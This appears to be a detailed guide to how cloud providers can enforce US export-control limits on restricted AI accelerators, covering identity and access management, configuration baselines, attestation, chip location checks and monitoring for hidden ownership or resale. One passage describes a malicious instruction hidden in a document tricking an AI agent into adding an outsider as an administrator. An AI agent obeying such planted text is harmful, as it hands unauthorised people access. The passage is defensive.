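Short-lived credentials are safer. When a job starts, the cluster gives it a signed token that identifies it. The job exchanges this token with the IAM system for a temporary credential, which might last an hour before it needs renewing. Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs across many servers, supports this method, and NVIDIA requires it. A customer that runs its own Kubernetes cluster can sign a token for any job, so the provider should accept that cluster's tokens only for principals inside the customer's own tenant.

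A job can keep running on the chips after its short-lived credential expires. The drone company's 60-hour training job would renew a one-hour credential about 60 times. If the provider refused a renewal on Saturday morning, the job could keep computing until it next had to fetch photographs or save its results. To take back the chips, the provider has to tell the scheduler to stop the job.

AI agents are harder to fit into this system. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses what to do next. A customer might use one to study the results of an experiment, design the next experiment and start a training job overnight. If the agent signs in with an engineer's credentials, its activity appears to be the engineer's. NVIDIA's specification has no separate category for agents, so its requirements for service accounts and workloads would apply to them.

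An agent that can start jobs should have its own account, a named person responsible for it, an expiry date and a limit well below the tenant's. It should not have the administrator role, since a malicious instruction hidden in a document might trick it into adding an outsider as a user. If it creates other agents, none of them should get more access than it has. All of a tenant's agents share its limit, so even a thousand agents at Tenant A could not use more than 6,332,800 TPP in total.

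The limit does not show whose work an agent is doing. A Dutch company could offer a research agent to customers in Shenzhen, and the provider's logs would show only the Dutch company's service account. If a company's agent takes requests from outsiders, the provider should treat the company like a reseller and ask who its customers are.

### Access borrowed from another tenant

Cloud providers usually let one tenant give another tenant's users access to its resources. A company might use this to let an outside consultant work on its data without creating a new account. When the resources include restricted accelerators, this sharing can make the provider's count inaccurate.

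If the Dutch company had 800 H200s in Tokyo and let Tenant A's engineers start jobs on 300 of them, the provider's records would still show 400 chips for Tenant A and none for covered customers at the Dutch company. Tenant A could actually use 700 chips, or 11,082,400 TPP, which is above the provider's quota before Tenant B gets any. BIS applies its rule to "direct or indirect access", which would probably include the use of borrowed chips.

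The first line of Tenant A's policy deals with this by checking the principal's home tenant, the tenant where the user's account was created. The Dutch company's policy needs the same line. When a user switches into a role in another tenant, the system must keep the user's home tenant in the session, because otherwise a consultant from Tenant A looks like one of the Dutch company's employees.

A complete ban would block some ordinary projects between companies. The provider can allow exceptions that name both tenants, set a maximum number of chips and count those chips against the quota if either tenant is covered or unverified. It should treat connections to other clouds the same way. NVIDIA requires Kubernetes clusters to issue identities that outside systems, including Amazon's and Google's, can check. A provider that accepts outside identities needs to know which company issued them.

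### The provider's own staff

A provider's administrators can do things that customers cannot, such as change a tenant's status, raise its limit, edit the policy or start a job directly through the scheduler. A salesperson with a large commission at stake has a reason to ask an administrator to do one of these things as a favour. The most worrying intruder may be one who steals an administrator's account.

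NVIDIA requires providers to give their operators only the access they need, protect it with multifactor authentication, review it periodically and remove it when someone leaves. Providers must log every manual action on live systems under the operator's name. High-risk actions need two authorised people, and the system must enforce this.

NVIDIA leaves providers to decide which actions are high-risk. For export control, these should include changing a customer's status to "not covered", raising a limit on restricted accelerators, editing the policy and approving access between tenants. One of the two people required for these actions should come from compliance. One person can lower a limit or mark a customer as covered, since a mistaken restriction is easy to fix and speed may be important.

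Break-glass access is an emergency exception that gives an engineer unusual powers for a short time to repair a system nobody can reach in the normal way. NVIDIA requires this access to expire automatically and the provider to log it and review it promptly. Repairing a broken server does not require giving a covered customer more computing power, so break-glass access shouldn't let engineers raise limits. If the sites have separate thresholds, the provider should also decide beforehand how much of Tenant B's work engineers may move to Tokyo in a power failure.

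### Taking access away

Access is most often removed because someone leaves the customer's company. NVIDIA requires clouds to support SCIM, a standard for automatically updating the cloud when users in the customer's directory join, leave or change groups. When an engineer leaves, she loses her groups in the directory and then her permissions in the cloud. Her personal API keys and any service accounts she created may remain active, so the provider should disable the keys and the customer should give the service accounts a new owner.

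SCIM doesn't help when the provider is cutting off the customer itself, because the customer controls the directory. The provider should first set the tenant's limit to zero so that nobody can start new jobs during the remaining steps. It can then cancel temporary credentials and keys, disable service accounts, stop running jobs and release reservations. Finally, it should check the scheduler's own count to confirm that the tenant has no chips left. Blocking sign-in is not enough, because jobs already running can continue for weeks without anyone signing in.

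A change in a customer's status usually calls for a less drastic response. Suppose the provider checks Tenant A only after it and Tenant B are already using 400 chips. When the reviewer changes Tenant A's status to covered, the two tenants' limits together exceed the quota. The policy for starting jobs won't detect this, since neither tenant has made a new request. The system should therefore add up the limits again whenever a status changes and raise an alarm if the total exceeds the quota.

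The provider then has to take back 15 full servers to get within its quota. It should block new jobs from Tenant A immediately, then let Tenant A save its partly trained model before the servers stop. BIS doesn't say how long a provider may take to do this. An hour or two is much easier to defend than waiting until the end of the monthly contract, and the provider should call its lawyer in the meantime.

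### What the standards contribute, and the missing question

SP 800-53 gives each control a short code. Five of them cover most of the steps above:

| Control | What an organisation has to do | Use with restricted accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approve accounts, review them, and disable those it no longer needs | Former staff and forgotten service accounts cannot start jobs |
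| AC-3, access enforcement | Make its systems apply the access rules it has approved | The scheduler enforces the reviewer's decision |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users and programs only the access their tasks require | Few people can start jobs, add users or raise limits |
| IA-2, identification and authentication | Identify each of its own users individually, along with programs acting for them | The logs show which employee changed a limit |
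| IA-12, identity proofing | Check evidence that a user is a particular real person | The provider knows who administers a tenant |

AC-3 is the control closest to the policy for Tenant A, and the catalogue includes optional role-based and attribute-based versions of it. IA-2 applies to an organisation's own users, such as employees and contractors, so for a cloud provider it mainly covers staff. IA-8 covers the customer's engineers, and IA-9 covers services that identify themselves to each other.

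None of these controls requires a provider to find out who owns its customer. IA-12 involves checking documents, but like NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, it deals with individuals, not companies. SP 800-53 mentions foreign ownership in its guidance on assessing suppliers, but that guidance doesn't apply to Tenant A, which is a customer.

NVIDIA's specification has the same gap. Its "ownership attribution" requirement for service accounts refers to the person or team responsible for the account. It also requires clouds to be able to import "embargo feeds" into their network filters. These can block connections from embargoed places, but they would not stop Tenant A's engineers, who connect from Singapore.

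The gap is understandable because NVIDIA wrote the document as a customer, to protect its data and rented chips from intruders, other tenants and careless operators. It had no need to ask providers to investigate NVIDIA. A cloud that meets the specification will be good at enforcing a customer's status, but the provider still has to establish that status by tracing the customer's owners.

### When the customer gets the whole machine

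These controls work best when the provider's software starts each job. With bare-metal rental, the provider hands over an entire server, and its IAM system controls only whether the customer gets it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends bare metal to tenants that want the strongest isolation, partly because it greatly reduces the operator's access to their work, but that reduced access also weakens the provider's control.

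If Tenant A rented its 400 H200s as bare metal, it would receive 50 servers and could run its own scheduler on them. The provider might log 50 handovers in a year but none of the thousands of jobs run on the servers. The checks on roles and home tenants would apply to whoever ordered the servers but not to the people using them.

The quota still works, because the customer can't use a server that the provider has not handed over. The provider should count all eight chips in each server from handover until return. The review date needs more attention, because the policy for Tenant A automatically stops new jobs when the date passes, but a bare-metal server keeps running. Short leases solve this if the provider checks the customer's status before each renewal and takes back the servers when the check fails.

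The provider relies on controls outside the machine to take back a server from an unwilling customer. The most useful is the baseboard management controller, which can cut the power. NVIDIA requires providers to keep these controllers on a separate, restricted network that tenants cannot reach. A customer that took over the controller might be able to stop the provider from switching the server off.

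Cloud providers can also control the network between servers. NVIDIA offers security profiles for InfiniBand, the fast network that links servers in many AI clusters. Two of these profiles are for bare-metal clouds. They put each tenant's servers in a separate partition, and the network keeps checking that the partitions are intact. This can stop one tenant from linking its chips to another's over InfiniBand, although the two could still exchange data more slowly over an ordinary connection.

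A provider can also keep control of the scheduler while renting out bare metal. The provider's own machines, outside the customer's cluster, run the Kubernetes software that assigns jobs and apply the policy to each one. NVIDIA already requires this separation for managed Kubernetes. However, many customers rent bare metal to get administrator access to the servers, and an administrator can start a program without going through the scheduler. The separation therefore works for export control only if the customer doesn't have that access.

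A provider may be unable to identify the final user even on a cluster it runs itself. NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* describes an arrangement in which the provider owns the cluster and the tenant owns the software that answers AI requests. The tenant's customers have accounts with the tenant, not the provider. A start-up could therefore serve a thousand companies and appear in the provider's records as a single principal.

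For the § 744.24 count, bare metal is riskier with customers the provider has left out of the count than with covered customers. All of Tenant A's chips already count against the quota, so it can't push the provider over the threshold by letting its parent's engineers use them. But if the Dutch company lends 800 bare-metal chips to a Chinese company, the provider would record no computing power going to covered customers when the true figure is 12,665,600 TPP. The provider should therefore put its strictest conditions on uncounted customers with large bare-metal clusters, such as the Dutch company.

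## Setting and holding the baseline configuration

Tenant A's limit, the policy that checks it and the restricted network for management controllers are all settings, and an engineer with the right access can undo any of them in seconds. So the provider needs an approved description of how its systems should be configured, and a way to detect when they no longer match it.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, covers setting and holding a baseline mainly in CM-2, CM-3 and CM-6. Under CM-2, an organisation documents a baseline configuration, reviews it regularly and updates it when the system changes. Under CM-3, it decides which kinds of change need approval, reviews each one before anybody makes it, and keeps a record. Under CM-6, it gives each setting the most restrictive value that still lets the system do its job, approves any exceptions and watches for changes. A provider of restricted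 accelerators should define the system's job as supplying computing power only to customers it has approved, in amounts it has approved.

NIST leaves the contents of the baseline to each organisation and has not yet written a version for AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson say the field lacks established standards. Their July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, analyses threats and suggests general remedies, as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to other work. A provider can use the draft to decide which threats to address, but it has to find specific settings elsewhere. NVIDIA's specification is more concrete, especially on networks and hardware.

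### What the baseline contains

The provider can count a customer's chips only if other customers can't use them, so the baseline starts with isolation between tenants. NVIDIA requires hard physical or logical separation of each tenant's network, data and computing, including storage. It also requires machines to prove their identity to each other and encrypt all traffic between them, which makes it harder to add an unrecorded server to a cluster. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which someone escapes from a virtual machine or container into the computer underneath. This matters for export control because the intruder could run jobs on chips that the provider has recorded under another company's name, as well as steal data, which is what security teams usually worry about.

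Isolation also has to hold when a server passes from one tenant to the next. Between tenants, NVIDIA requires providers to destroy the encryption keys for the old data, wipe the memory, including the memory on the accelerators, and reset the server's firmware settings and security chip. Besides protecting the outgoing customer's data, the provider should make sure that customer leaves no software behind. If Tenant A's administrator hid a program in the firmware of a bare-metal server, Tenant A might keep using the server after the provider rented it to the Dutch company. Resetting the firmware's settings may not remove such a program, so the provider should also reinstall approved firmware.

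Management interfaces need to be closed because people can use them to reach the chips without going through the scheduler. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a baseboard management controller can change a server's firmware and control how it starts. NVIDIA requires providers to block access to these controllers from the internet and the ordinary office network, and to let administrators in only through a specially secured server. Other management addresses, such as the one that controls a Kubernetes cluster, must also be off the public internet by default. Compliance staff can also use the controllers' records of power draw. If the inventory lists a server as unassigned but it is drawing full power, somebody is probably using it.

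The baseline should list the approved firmware versions and system images (ready-made copies of the operating system and other software), each with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. NVIDIA requires Secure Boot, which prevents a server from starting an operating system without a trusted signature. This protects the software that reports each chip's serial number and use to the provider. Someone who altered that software could make eight busy accelerators look idle. Bare-metal customers often install their own operating system, so the provider can control the firmware on those servers but has to measure use from outside them.

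For the scheduler, the baseline should include the rules for refusing requests, the default limit of zero for new tenants, and instructions for what to do when a site is full or fails. It should also list the sites each tenant may use, including for backups and emergencies. The hardware has a similar regional limit. If the provider sends spare H200s from Tokyo to a new site in Malaysia, it may need a licence for the move, regardless of who will use them. The inventory system should therefore block a server from entering service anywhere except its recorded site until compliance staff approve the change.

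Logs need a common clock because the provider has to know how many chips its covered customers could use at any one moment. Suppose Tenant A gives up 200 chips in Tokyo at 14:00:00 and Tenant B receives 200 in Osaka 30 seconds later. If Osaka's clock is a minute slow, it will log Tenant B's start as 13:59:30, and covered customers will seem to have had 200 more chips than they did. An error in the other direction could hide a real overlap. The provider should set every system's clock from the same trusted source and raise an alarm if one drifts by more than a second or so.

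NVIDIA requires clouds to keep audit logs for at least 30 days. That may be enough to investigate last week's break-in, but a dispute about a covered customer could begin years after the customer left. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years, which is a sensible minimum for the logs that link tenants to chips.

The provider also needs backups of the baseline, the tenant register, the inventory and these logs, stored where the administrators of the live systems can't delete them. But if the provider restored its tenant register from a copy made before the reviewer traced Tenant A's owners, the register would again list Tenant A as an ordinary Singapore company. After any restore, the provider should therefore reapply every later change of status before the scheduler accepts new requests.

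### One setting, from approval to repair

Suppose the provider has separated its Tokyo and Osaka sites so that Tenants A and B can each have 400 H200s without a § 744.24 licence. Each tenant can use only its own site. But BIS might still treat the sites as linked if they share other customers' jobs, so the provider wants each scheduler to keep every job at the site where it arrived.

An engineer proposes a setting for both schedulers, "move jobs between sites: off". CM-3 requires reviewers to consider the effect on security and privacy before they approve a change. The provider should also require them to consider whether the change could affect who can use restricted accelerators, how many they can use, or where. This change could, so it needs approval from compliance as well as operations. The reviewers accept that some customers will wait longer when one site is busy. The provider adds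 the setting to version 12 of the baseline and keeps version 11 so that it can later show which rules applied on which date.

Software then copies the approved value to both schedulers and reads it back. Because a scheduler can store a setting correctly and still fail to apply it, an engineer also fills a small group of test servers in Tokyo and submits one more job, which should wait in Tokyo even though Osaka has room.

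At 02:10 one Saturday, a storage fault stops half the servers in Tokyo. The engineer on call uses emergency access to turn on the setting that lets customers' jobs run in Osaka, and plans to turn it off in the morning.

A separate program reads the current settings of both schedulers every five minutes. It reads them directly from the schedulers because the approved file still shows "off". At 02:15 it finds the difference, which engineers call configuration drift, finds no approved change to explain it, and alerts operations and compliance. The program runs under an account that the schedulers' administrators don't control, because otherwise one of them could switch it off before making a change.

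CM-6 has an optional extension for responding to unauthorised changes, and one response is to restore the approved value automatically. This works well when the approved value is also the cautious one. The program turns the setting off at 02:15, five minutes after it was changed, and no more jobs leave Tokyo. But 30 jobs have already moved to Osaka. They keep running there until 02:50, 40 minutes after the change, when the provider stops them after letting their owners save their work.

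The provider then records who changed the setting, when and why, which jobs moved and whose they were. If the sites were linked during those 40 minutes, covered customers had access to 12,665,600 TPP, which is 665,600 over the threshold. The provider has a good argument that they weren't, because briefly sharing work in an emergency, between sites with separate data, falls well short of running them as a unified whole. But BIS has not said how long sites must share work before they become linked, so a lawyer should review the record. The provider should also change its emergency access so that an engineer acting alone can no longer turn on this setting.

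An annual audit would almost certainly have missed the change. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centers in general need to replace snapshot-based audits with automated, real-time logging. They also report that hardware in very large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. Each replacement server arrives with whatever firmware the factory or repair shop installed, so even legitimate maintenance constantly produces drift. The provider should keep a new server out of the cluster until it matches the baseline.

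All this maintenance can make important alarms easy to miss, so the provider can sort alarms by their relevance to export control. A difference from the baseline that could affect who uses the chips, how many they use or where needs a response within minutes, while an outdated text editor on a test server can wait a few days.

AI agents that repair servers need the same restrictions as on-call engineers. Guo and Tomlinson count agents among a data center's insiders and recommend that a human give final approval for critical actions. An agent can detect drift and propose a repair, but it shouldn't be able to approve a new value for a setting that controls access to restricted accelerators.

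### Why blocking an IP address doesn't identify a company

The embargo feeds in NVIDIA's specification are lists of IP addresses, the numbers that a network uses to deliver data to devices. Clouds must also be able to import lists of addresses by country. Companies that sell these lists use registration records, network routes and measurements to estimate where each address is. The filter drops any connection that comes from an address on the list.

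The method can work reasonably well for blocking a place. It works badly for a rule based on a company's headquarters:

| Who connects | Apparent location | Filter that blocks China | Covered customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A's engineers | Singapore | Lets them in | Yes |
| A Shenzhen company using a virtual private network | Japan | Lets it in | Yes |
| A Dutch company's employee on a business trip | Shanghai | Keeps her out | No |
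| A Shenzhen company connecting directly | Shenzhen | Keeps it out | Yes |

Only the last row gives the right answer. Even there, the filter may be too strict, because a provider can lawfully serve covered customers below the threshold if no other restriction applies.

An embargo list meant for general trade sanctions may leave out Chinese addresses. The United States has an arms embargo on China but still allows most trade with it, unlike with North Korea or Cuba. The provider should check which countries its list covers and whether its filter can hold the whole list. NVIDIA asks providers to state the maximum number of entries they support. If a list has 600,000 entries and the filter holds 500,000, some addresses will get through.

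NVIDIA requires providers to specify which equipment enforces the filtering rules and where it sits in the data path. The location matters because a bare-metal customer can turn off a filter that runs in its server's operating system, but not one in the provider's network switch. Because the address lists change constantly, the baseline should specify the supplier, the countries and a maximum age, such as 24 hours, instead of the addresses themselves.

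Providers should still use these filters, since some sanctions depend on location and blocking known hostile addresses improves security. Providers can also use connection records to check what customers have told them. If a customer said that all its staff were in Rotterdam but most of them sign in from Shenzhen, the provider should ask why.

### How a baseline for confidentiality differs

Many cloud providers already have a baseline designed to keep customers' data secret. Most of it also helps with export control, because an intruder who can steal a model can often use the chips too. But some settings that are good for secrecy are irrelevant to export control, and a few make it harder.

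| Matter | Baseline for confidentiality only | Baseline for restricted accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The provider can't read the customer's data | Doesn't affect the count, but may stop the provider from checking a stated use |
| Logs | Show who opened which data, for as long as security needs | Show which company could use which chips, for years |
| Reserved but idle chips | Harmless | Count towards the total |
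| A customer lending its accounts | The customer's decision | May hide a covered customer |
| Moving jobs between sites | Fine if the data stays protected | May link the sites or break a regional limit |
| A customer's new parent company | Usually irrelevant | May change its status and the total |

A provider could therefore pass a strict confidentiality audit while renting covered customers five times the § 744.24 threshold, with nothing stolen and every user properly signed in.

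The two aims conflict most over confidential computing, which protects a customer's valuable model but can stop the provider from checking that a supposed recommender system isn't a language model. The provider can still count the chips without reading the model. For the few customers that rely on the recommender exemption, the provider can ask for more evidence as a condition of the contract.

### The baseline in the AI Diffusion Rule

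The US government's most detailed security baseline for data centers with restricted accelerators was part of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It applied to validated end users, which are companies that BIS approves in advance so that suppliers can ship to them without a separate licence each time. BIS had opened this programme to data centers three months earlier, in October 2024, with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*.

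Paragraph 14 of the guidelines used FedRAMP as its starting point. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government checks the security of cloud services before its agencies use them. BIS chose FedRAMP's High level, which is meant for systems where a failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. That level includes roughly 400 controls from SP 800-53, including CM-2, CM-3 and CM-6, so BIS could require configuration control without writing its own controls.

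BIS added nine more controls from the same catalogue. Two of them concern configuration. CM-7(4) requires an organisation to list and block forbidden software, and CM-11(2) allows only users with special privileges to install programs. A provider could apply these to its own management systems, but they are poorly suited to rented servers, which customers often rent in order to install software. The other additions included a security operations center and guards at the entrances. An accredited outside assessor would have had to attest to compliance every year.

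The same paragraph required software and hardware to "detect and defeat tampering", and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. It also banned windows in the core server areas and required round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The rest of the security section covered the data center's ownership, AI software, shipping, disposal and staff. For example, the operator had to report theft or tampering in transit within 30 days. It also had to check whether staff with unescorted access were on sanctions lists or had worked for the government or military of a D:5 country.

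Paragraph 15 gave special protection to the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for asking the model questions. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months takes a speed of about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

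This baseline mostly protects secrets and hardware. Its paragraph on ownership covers the data center's owners, not its customers. The closest match to the needs of § 744.24 is a short requirement in paragraph 15 to keep usage logs and "establish accountability for usage". BIS put its customer controls elsewhere in the guidelines, including due diligence on end users and a limit on training the largest models for certain foreign companies.

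FedRAMP High was still a defensible choice. Large American cloud companies already had services that met it, and assessors knew how to test them. But a small operator in Brazil with no American government customers would have had to build an expensive programme mainly to satisfy BIS.

According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, eight months after most of the rule, and BIS had abandoned the rule by then. Nobody therefore had to comply, but BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* were still in the printed regulations in August 2026 and could easily have misled an operator who found them there.

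**What survives after November 2026.** When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it amended Part 748, where the guidelines were printed, among other parts. BIS kept the worldwide control on foreign-made chips and a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. The exception covers making and storing chips, and Hogan Lovells notes that companies can't use it to train AI models. Neither the control nor the exception sets a security baseline for cloud providers.

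The security paragraphs are therefore most likely gone, along with the requirement for FedRAMP High. The validated-end-user programme for data centers is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule doesn't necessarily end the programme. A company that wants this status should check the current text of Part 748 and ask BIS what security it now expects.

BIS can also write similar terms into a particular licence, as it has done with some of the old rule's customer checks. Otherwise the paragraphs are only a model. A provider applying for a § 744.24 licence could borrow the ones on tampering, shipping and usage logs, because they show what BIS once thought a trustworthy data center should do, but that alone would not justify paying for FedRAMP High.

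### What attestation and chip location can prove

Hardware attestation lets a provider check remotely which software a server started with. NVIDIA requires every platform to have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that makes this possible. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next and adds the hash to a record in the TPM before handing over control. The software can add to this record but can't erase it without restarting the server.

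The provider's checking system then sends the server a random number. The TPM returns this number with its record of hashes, signed with a key that never leaves the TPM. The provider confirms the signature and compares the hashes with the baseline. The random number prevents a server from reusing a record signed before somebody altered its firmware. Nvidia's recent data-center accelerators can produce a similar signed report about their own firmware.

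Attestation gives the provider better evidence than an ordinary settings check, because altered software can report a false version but can't easily forge the signature on an attestation. It can also confirm that the accelerators in a rack are the ones in the inventory, so a thief can't swap in cheaper cards unnoticed. The provider could also share the results with the company that sold it the chips. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that continuous compliance results could build trust among "users, operators, and exporters".

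The TPM's record mainly covers startup, so it may not show an attack on software that is already running. Approved firmware can also contain an undiscovered flaw. If a bare-metal customer installs its own operating system, the provider has no approved hash to compare it with and can check only the firmware.

Checking a chip's location requires a different test. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS asked some applicants for validated-end-user status how they would verify that their chips had not left the approved country. It gave the example of measuring "the ping times to nearby secure servers", meaning how long a message takes to reach each server and come back.

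Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of ping time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip responds to a secure server in Tokyo within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometres away. That rules out Osaka, about 400 kilometres from Tokyo, and Shanghai, more than 1,700 kilometres away. Someone can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the response can't travel faster than light.

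The chip has to sign the answer with its own key. Otherwise a smuggler could move it to Shanghai and leave a cheap computer in Tokyo to reply in its place. Signing and indirect cable routes add time, so a chip that really is in Tokyo might take 10 milliseconds to reply, which proves only that it is within 1,000 kilometres. That rules out Shanghai but not Osaka. The method is better at showing that a chip hasn't gone to a distant country than at showing which building it is in.

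Knowing where chips are would help BIS enforce the rules on shipping them to China or through the five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. It would help much less with § 744.24, which applies even when the chips stay where they should be. If an engineer in Shenzhen uses an accelerator in Tokyo remotely, the accelerator's ping time to a nearby server doesn't change.

Attestation doesn't identify her either. If she borrows the Dutch company's account and starts the approved image, the server sends the same signed hashes as it would for one of the company's own engineers.

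## Finding hidden ownership, sharing and resale after access begins

The Dutch company with 800 H200s in Tokyo passed every check when it signed up. It had Dutch owners, a real product and engineers who used their own accounts, so the provider correctly left its chips out of the covered-customer total. Suppose a group in Shenzhen buys the company a year later. The engineers, their security keys and the servers stay the same, but from the day the sale closes, the provider is supplying 12,665,600 TPP to a covered customer. That amount alone exceeds the § 744.24 threshold.

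Resale can have the same effect. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 H200s and passes 200 of them on to a Chinese company. Together with Tenant A's 400, that gives covered customers 600 chips. If the Chinese company takes another 160 from the reseller, the total rises to 760 chips, or 12,032,320 TPP. The reseller's allocation stays at 1,000 chips, so the provider's scheduler never receives a request to refuse.

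Engineers may also lend their accounts to people at another company, sometimes for a joint project that nobody thought to report. A customer's order can also grow too large for the check it originally passed. The provider may have approved the drone company's 64 chips automatically, which was reasonable for an order of that size, and then raised the company's limit a little each quarter until it had 500 chips, without anyone ever tracing its owners.

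BIS requires a licence when a data center's use changes in this way after the chips arrive, but the operator can apply in time only if it learns of the change. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, advises them to build export checks into the whole "customer life cycle" but leaves them to set the timetable.

### Which checks to repeat

The easiest check to repeat is the search of the restricted-party lists. The provider already has the names of its customers and their owners, so software can search for them again whenever the US government changes a list. The search has to include aliases. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule listing Megaspeed gives "7Road International" as an alias for both the Singapore and the Thai Megaspeed companies. A provider that searched only for "Megaspeed" could miss a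 customer that signed up under the other name.

Frequent screening doesn't help if the government is slow to list a company. According to a timeline from the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Commerce added it to the Entity List in November 2026. For the 17 months after Nvidia's decision, a cloud provider could have searched the Entity List every night without finding Megaspeed. Diplomacy may have contributed to the delay. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

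The provider can require customers to report a sale of their company. The contract should cover any agreement to sell the company, any new owner above a set percentage, any new right to appoint directors and any move of headquarters, at every level up to the ultimate parent. Ideally, the customer would give notice when the parties sign the deal, because large sales often take months to close. Some customers will have promised to keep a deal secret until they announce it, so a workable clause might require notice on the day of the announcement and at least 30 days before closing. BIS may take more than 30 days to decide on a licence, so the provider should be ready to reduce the number of chips the customer can use on closing day.

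The provider shouldn't rely on notices alone, because customers forget to send them and a small subsidiary may not know that someone has bought its parent's parent. Many registries and commercial data services send an alert when a company's filings change. For owners in places that don't publish shareholders, such as the British Virgin Islands company above Tenant A, a reviewer has to ask for a new certified register. She could request one every year for most customers and every six months for those with large clusters that the provider has left out of the covered-customer total.

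**Billing and usage.** The accounts department may be the first to notice a new owner, because a different company starts paying the invoices or the customer asks to move its contract to a new subsidiary. The provider should send such requests to the reviewer before anyone approves them. It can also compare usage with what the customer said at sign-up. For example, if a company that reported twelve employees has 300 active user accounts, it may have hired more staff or given outsiders access.

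**Sign-in records.** If one account is active in Rotterdam and Singapore ten minutes apart, two people may be sharing it, or one person may have switched on a virtual private network. An account that starts jobs at every hour of the day for a month may belong to several people, or to a script that should have its own service account, and either problem is worth fixing. The provider should also review requests to add an email domain or to give another tenant's users access, because these can show that a second company has started using the service through the customer's account.

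**Audits.** For the reseller with 1,000 H200s, an auditor could pick a past date and ask for a list of every end customer and how many chips each had that day. The chips on the list plus the idle chips should add up to 1,000. If the reseller accounts for only 880, the auditor asks who had the other 120. She then traces the owners of the largest end customers again and calls a few of the others herself. The provider needs the right to these audits in the original contract, because a reseller with something to hide won't agree to them later.

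| Change | Check most likely to find it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys the customer | Ownership notice or registry alert | The customer stays silent and the registry doesn't publish owners |
| The customer starts reselling | Comparison of accounts and jobs with its stated business | Resale can look like ordinary growth |
| Staff lend their accounts | Sign-in records | The borrowers may work in the same office |
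| A reseller's Chinese customer grows | End-customer lists and audits | The latest list may be months old |
| The US government lists a customer | Daily screening | The government may act late |

### What a provider can learn without reading customers' data

None of these checks requires the provider to look at a customer's files or model. Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that controls based on billing data need not involve privacy trade-offs. That is true of the number of chips and hours, but less true of sign-in records, which can show where an engineer was each day, when she worked and which colleagues she worked with.

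Records like these are generally personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company may process it to comply with a legal obligation, but only one under EU law or a member state's law, so an American export rule doesn't qualify by itself. A provider in Frankfurt would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and show that it collects no more than it needs.

One sensible approach is to have software summarize each tenant's accounts, including how many are active, which countries they connect from and which chips they can reach, and to let compliance staff open an individual's records only after an alert and with a written reason. The provider should describe this monitoring in the contract. If it also trains its own models, it should keep usage records away from its AI teams, because customers may worry more about a rival watching their training runs than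 about BIS.

Network traffic and power draw can show that 400 chips are working together on one job, but not who the job is for. Training a model for a company in Rotterdam produces much the same traffic as training one for a company in Shenzhen. Monitoring therefore helps the reviewer decide what to ask, but she still needs documents and conversations to get the answers.

Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures from American providers every six months on the computing power they supplied to each region. They suggested that information should flow only from companies to the government, to limit antitrust problems. This may be more useful under the new rule than it was in 2023. The § 744.24 threshold applies to one data center or a linked group, and no provider can see how much a Chinese company rents in total from unrelated operators. BIS could add up the figures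 if it asked providers for them. The reports would have to group customers by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, because totals by region would count Tenant A under Singapore.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10,000 tenants, and 20 of them are covered customers hiding their ownership. The provider combines its billing and sign-in checks into one test, which catches 90% of these customers and wrongly flags 2% of the other tenants.

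| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed covered customers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other tenants | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |

Only 18 of the test's 218 alerts are correct, about one in twelve. Honest tenants outnumber concealed ones by 499 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the real cases do. A provider that automatically suspended every flagged tenant would cut off about 200 honest customers along with the 18 concealed ones.

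If a reviewer spent three days tracing the owners of each flagged tenant, the 218 alerts would take 654 working days, or about a year's work for three people. A half-hour first look at each alert would take about 14 working days in total and might clear most of them, because many will have a simple explanation in the file, such as a new office in Singapore.

A second test can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose the provider searches company registries for every tenant flagged by the sign-in and billing test, and this search also catches 90% of the concealed customers but wrongly flags 10% of the honest tenants. About 16 of the 18 real cases remain, along with 20 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are correct, but the provider has missed two more real cases. It would do better to use the second test to decide which alerts to investigate first than to dismiss the alerts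 that the second test doesn't confirm. If both tests used the same sign-in records, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

The provider can also limit the test to customers with enough chips to matter. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 tenants have at least 64 accelerators each, and ten of the concealed customers are among them. The original test, applied only to those 200, produces nine true alerts and about four false ones. The provider can fully review the ownership of all thirteen flagged tenants, and probably of all 200 over a year.

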